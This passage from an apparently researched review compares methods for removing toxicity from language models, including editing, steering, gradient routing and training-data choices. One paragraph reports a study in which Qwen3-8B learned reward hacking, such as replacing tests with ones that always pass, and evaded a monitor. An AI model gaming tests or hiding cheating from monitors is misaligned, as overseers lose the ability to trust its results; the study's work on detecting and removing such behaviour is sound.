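The table compares ToxEdit with three other editors. The first number in each cell is the average success rate against attacks that differ from the one used for the edit. The second shows how similar the model's answers to harmless requests were before and after the edit, where 100 means no change.

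| Method | LLaMA3-8B | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 90.6 / 64.7 | 74.0 / 76.0 | 19.8 / 95.4 |
| WISE | 78.1 / 61.4 | 57.8 / 75.0 | 25.1 / 82.9 |
| DINM | 99.4 / 3.9 | 86.7 / 13.6 | 74.0 / 66.2 |
| ToxEdit | 98.6 / 95.4 | 98.7 / 98.0 | 98.0 / 94.6 |

Of the four, only ToxEdit did well on both measures on every model. The detector accounts for nearly all its advantage on harmless requests. Without it, similarity on LLaMA3-8B fell from 95.4 to 6.7, while the defence rate rose slightly, to 99.3. So the edit itself is as crude as DINM's, and the model keeps its abilities because harmless prompts rarely trigger the edit. This supports the suggestion in DeStein to combine steering with a toxicity classifier.

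The result depends on the detector's training data. When Lu, Zhou and colleagues trained it on 1,000 prompts from other sources, the defence rate stayed near 100% but similarity dropped to about 65. They describe this as better than earlier methods, but one of those methods, FT-L, scored 64.7 on the same model. A detector trained on one collection of prompts may therefore misroute many harmless requests from elsewhere.

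ToxEdit also separates inputs, whereas DeStein tries to separate properties within an activation. If a moderator pastes in an abusive comment and asks what makes it abusive, the input contains toxicity but the model needs its full abilities to answer, and the detector can send the whole prompt down only one path. The benchmark doesn't test such requests, and most of its "toxicity" is dangerous instructions, such as how to smuggle goods, rather than insults.

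High success rates for editing methods can also be misleading. Dong and colleagues found that many of the answers safety classifiers had marked as safe after DINM edits were strings like "Car. Car. Car.", a problem they call pseudo-detoxification. Of the six models they tested, only Qwen2-7B became safe without noticeable repetition. When they applied ten edits one after another, failures fell steadily only on Llama2-7B. On some of the other models, later edits led to repetition, and on Ministral-8B the edits interfered with one another and unsafe answers increased. They did not test ToxEdit, whose developers report fluent answers to harmless requests but acknowledge that it sometimes repeats sentences.

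### Reserving part of the model for toxicity

All these methods look for toxicity in a model that has already learned it. Gradient routing lets developers choose in advance where the model will store it. Normally, each training text updates all of a model's weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (*Gradient Routing*, 2024) multiply these updates by masks that depend on the text, so that chosen texts change only chosen parts of the network, which developers can then delete.

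One of their experiments produced something very similar to a steering vector. While training a model with 303 million parameters, they routed the updates for the word "California" to the first number of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, adding a single value to that number made the model write about California. The researchers had chosen this direction before training and didn't have to infer it from pairs, so the separation is direct in the sense used for DeStein.

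It was still imprecise, because "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also ended up closely aligned with that number, although the researchers had routed none of them. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption and regard it as an advantage, since labels never cover everything. With toxicity, absorption could bring in slurs that a classifier missed, but also the names of the groups those slurs target. Deleting the component might then make the model worse at writing about those groups.

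*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved the method with a version called SGTM. SGTM reserves some attention heads and feed-forward units for the unwanted material. Text labelled as unwanted updates only the reserved weights. Some of the text labelled as acceptable passes through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so that the model learns to work without them. The remaining text updates all the weights. After training, SGTM sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

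One test of SGTM used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. At any given level of performance on other topics, SGTM removed more biology than filtering out the biology articles did. This was true even when performance was measured on neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry, which are the hardest to preserve. SGTM needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. To relearn biology, the SGTM model needed 92 million tokens of further training, compared with 13 million for a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method applied after training. A model trained with strict filtering, which also removed the neighbouring subjects, needed as many tokens as the SGTM model.

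Routing can also work after pretraining. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, add two sets of new units to a trained model, one to keep and one to delete. When a monitor flags bad behaviour, only the units to be deleted learn from it. The behaviour was reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, for example by replacing a test with one that always passes. The monitor could detect only this form of cheating.

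Penalising flagged answers taught Qwen3-8B to cheat on about 26% of tasks in a way the monitor missed. With routing, the complete model cheated on up to 38% of tasks, but cheating fell almost to zero after the researchers deleted the second set of units. The model also solved 16 percentage points more of the honest tasks than it had before training. Preventative steering with a mean-difference vector reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and the model solved fewer honest tasks. This is one of the few direct comparisons between routing and a mean-difference method, although cheating is a narrower behaviour than toxicity.

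Gradient routing would inherit some of the problems of toxicity classifiers. If the classifier flags posts in African-American English, the model will store some of its knowledge of the dialect in the weights that developers later delete. Routing is still subject to the proven conflict between removing toxicity and preserving correlated attributes such as anger. Developers also have to retrain the model, or at least add and train new units, whereas they can compute a DeStein vector from a few dozen texts.

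*DETER* (2026) applies short bursts of suppression throughout pretraining to make the unwanted knowledge harder to acquire. It reserves no weights, so the suppression acts on the same parameters that learn everything else.

### More toxic data, or less

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that filtering toxic text out of the training data to make a model less toxic can backfire, because a model that has seen little toxicity may represent it poorly and be harder to steer away from toxic output.

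Their reasoning starts from crowding. If a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, the features' directions must overlap. They measure a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's direction. With N features in M dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least

√[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)]

In a toy transformer with 12 features and 4 dimensions, this gives 0.43. When one group of features was rare in the training data, its entanglement was much higher than the others'. It fell towards their average of about 0.8 as the researchers added more examples.

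For larger models, the same formula gives a small unavoidable overlap, only about 0.015 for 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions. For 1,000 features in a 64-dimensional attention head, the overlap is 0.12, and deleting a direction with that much overlap would weaken the other feature by less than 1%. Real models may have much more overlap than the minimum, but crowding alone doesn't force toxicity to overlap heavily with another feature.

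Li, Chen and colleagues tested the idea on a real language model by training versions of Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. The proportion of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%. They then applied inference-time intervention to the 30 attention heads where they could best detect toxicity.

Without steering, toxicity rose as the amount of 4chan text increased. With steering, it fell until the amount was moderate and then rose. Li, Chen and colleagues found that combining toxic pretraining data with prompts and steering balanced toxicity and general capabilities better than standard fine-tuning methods did. Models trained on more 4chan text also recognised toxic statements better, an ability that filtering tends to damage.

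The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker. Toxicity probes were on average only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on the most 4chan text than in the model trained on none, though the gain was larger for a few attention heads. The researchers measured entanglement itself only in the toy model. The versions with more 4chan text were also trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens compared with 20.1 billion, so some of the improvement might have come from the extra training. Training another version with the same amount of extra clean text would have tested this.

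Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, instead propose rewriting toxic text before training a model on it. Their method, HSPD, prompts a language model to rewrite each toxic sentence while keeping its meaning. At every word, it compares this model with a smaller one trained on toxic text and lowers the scores of words that the smaller model favours. It then generates several versions and picks the one that best combines low toxicity with similarity to the original.

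After fine-tuning on the rewritten hate speech, GPT2-XL's toxicity probability on familiar subjects fell from 0.54 to 0.18, compared with 0.42 for UniDetox. The abstract reports a drop from 0.42 to 0.18, but 0.42 is the earlier methods' score, not the untreated model's. On disability prompts, the probability fell from 0.40 to 0.19, compared with 0.25 for UniDetox. MMLU accuracy fell by only one point, but the output became much less varied, with the share of distinct two-word sequences falling from 0.43 to 0.22. On LLaMA2-7B, perplexity more than doubled, from 7.5 to 18.4. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that strong detoxification can make the output sound like a template and weaken sarcasm and emotional intensity.

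The researchers used Detoxify both to choose the rewrites for HSPD and to score the finished models. Critics found the same circularity in methods based on Perspective. It can't explain the whole effect, because toxicity on familiar subjects fell to 0.26 even in a version that didn't use Detoxify to select rewrites.

These results don't settle whether cleaning the data at its source is better than adding toxic text and steering later. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned models that had already learned from unfiltered web text, so they didn't test a model trained only on the rewritten version. Such a model might write less toxic text but also be worse at recognising insults. Testing this would require pretraining one model on a toxic corpus and another on its rewritten version, steering both, and measuring recognition as well as toxicity. The rewriting would also produce many parallel pairs of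 toxic and rewritten text, though probably with the same shared changes in tone that affect DeStein's pairs.
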